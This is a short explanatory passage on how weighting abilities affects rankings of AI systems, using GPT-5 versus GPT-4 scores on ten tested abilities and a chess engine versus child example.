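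Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on each of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, so no weighting would put GPT-4 ahead. Weights can change the order only when each system is better than the other at something, and even then people may not need to agree on them exactly. Suppose a test covers chess and a long list of everyday tasks. A chess engine gets full marks for chess and none for the other tasks, while a child gets the reverse. The engine ranks higher only if chess has more than half of the total weight, and hardly anyone would give it that much.
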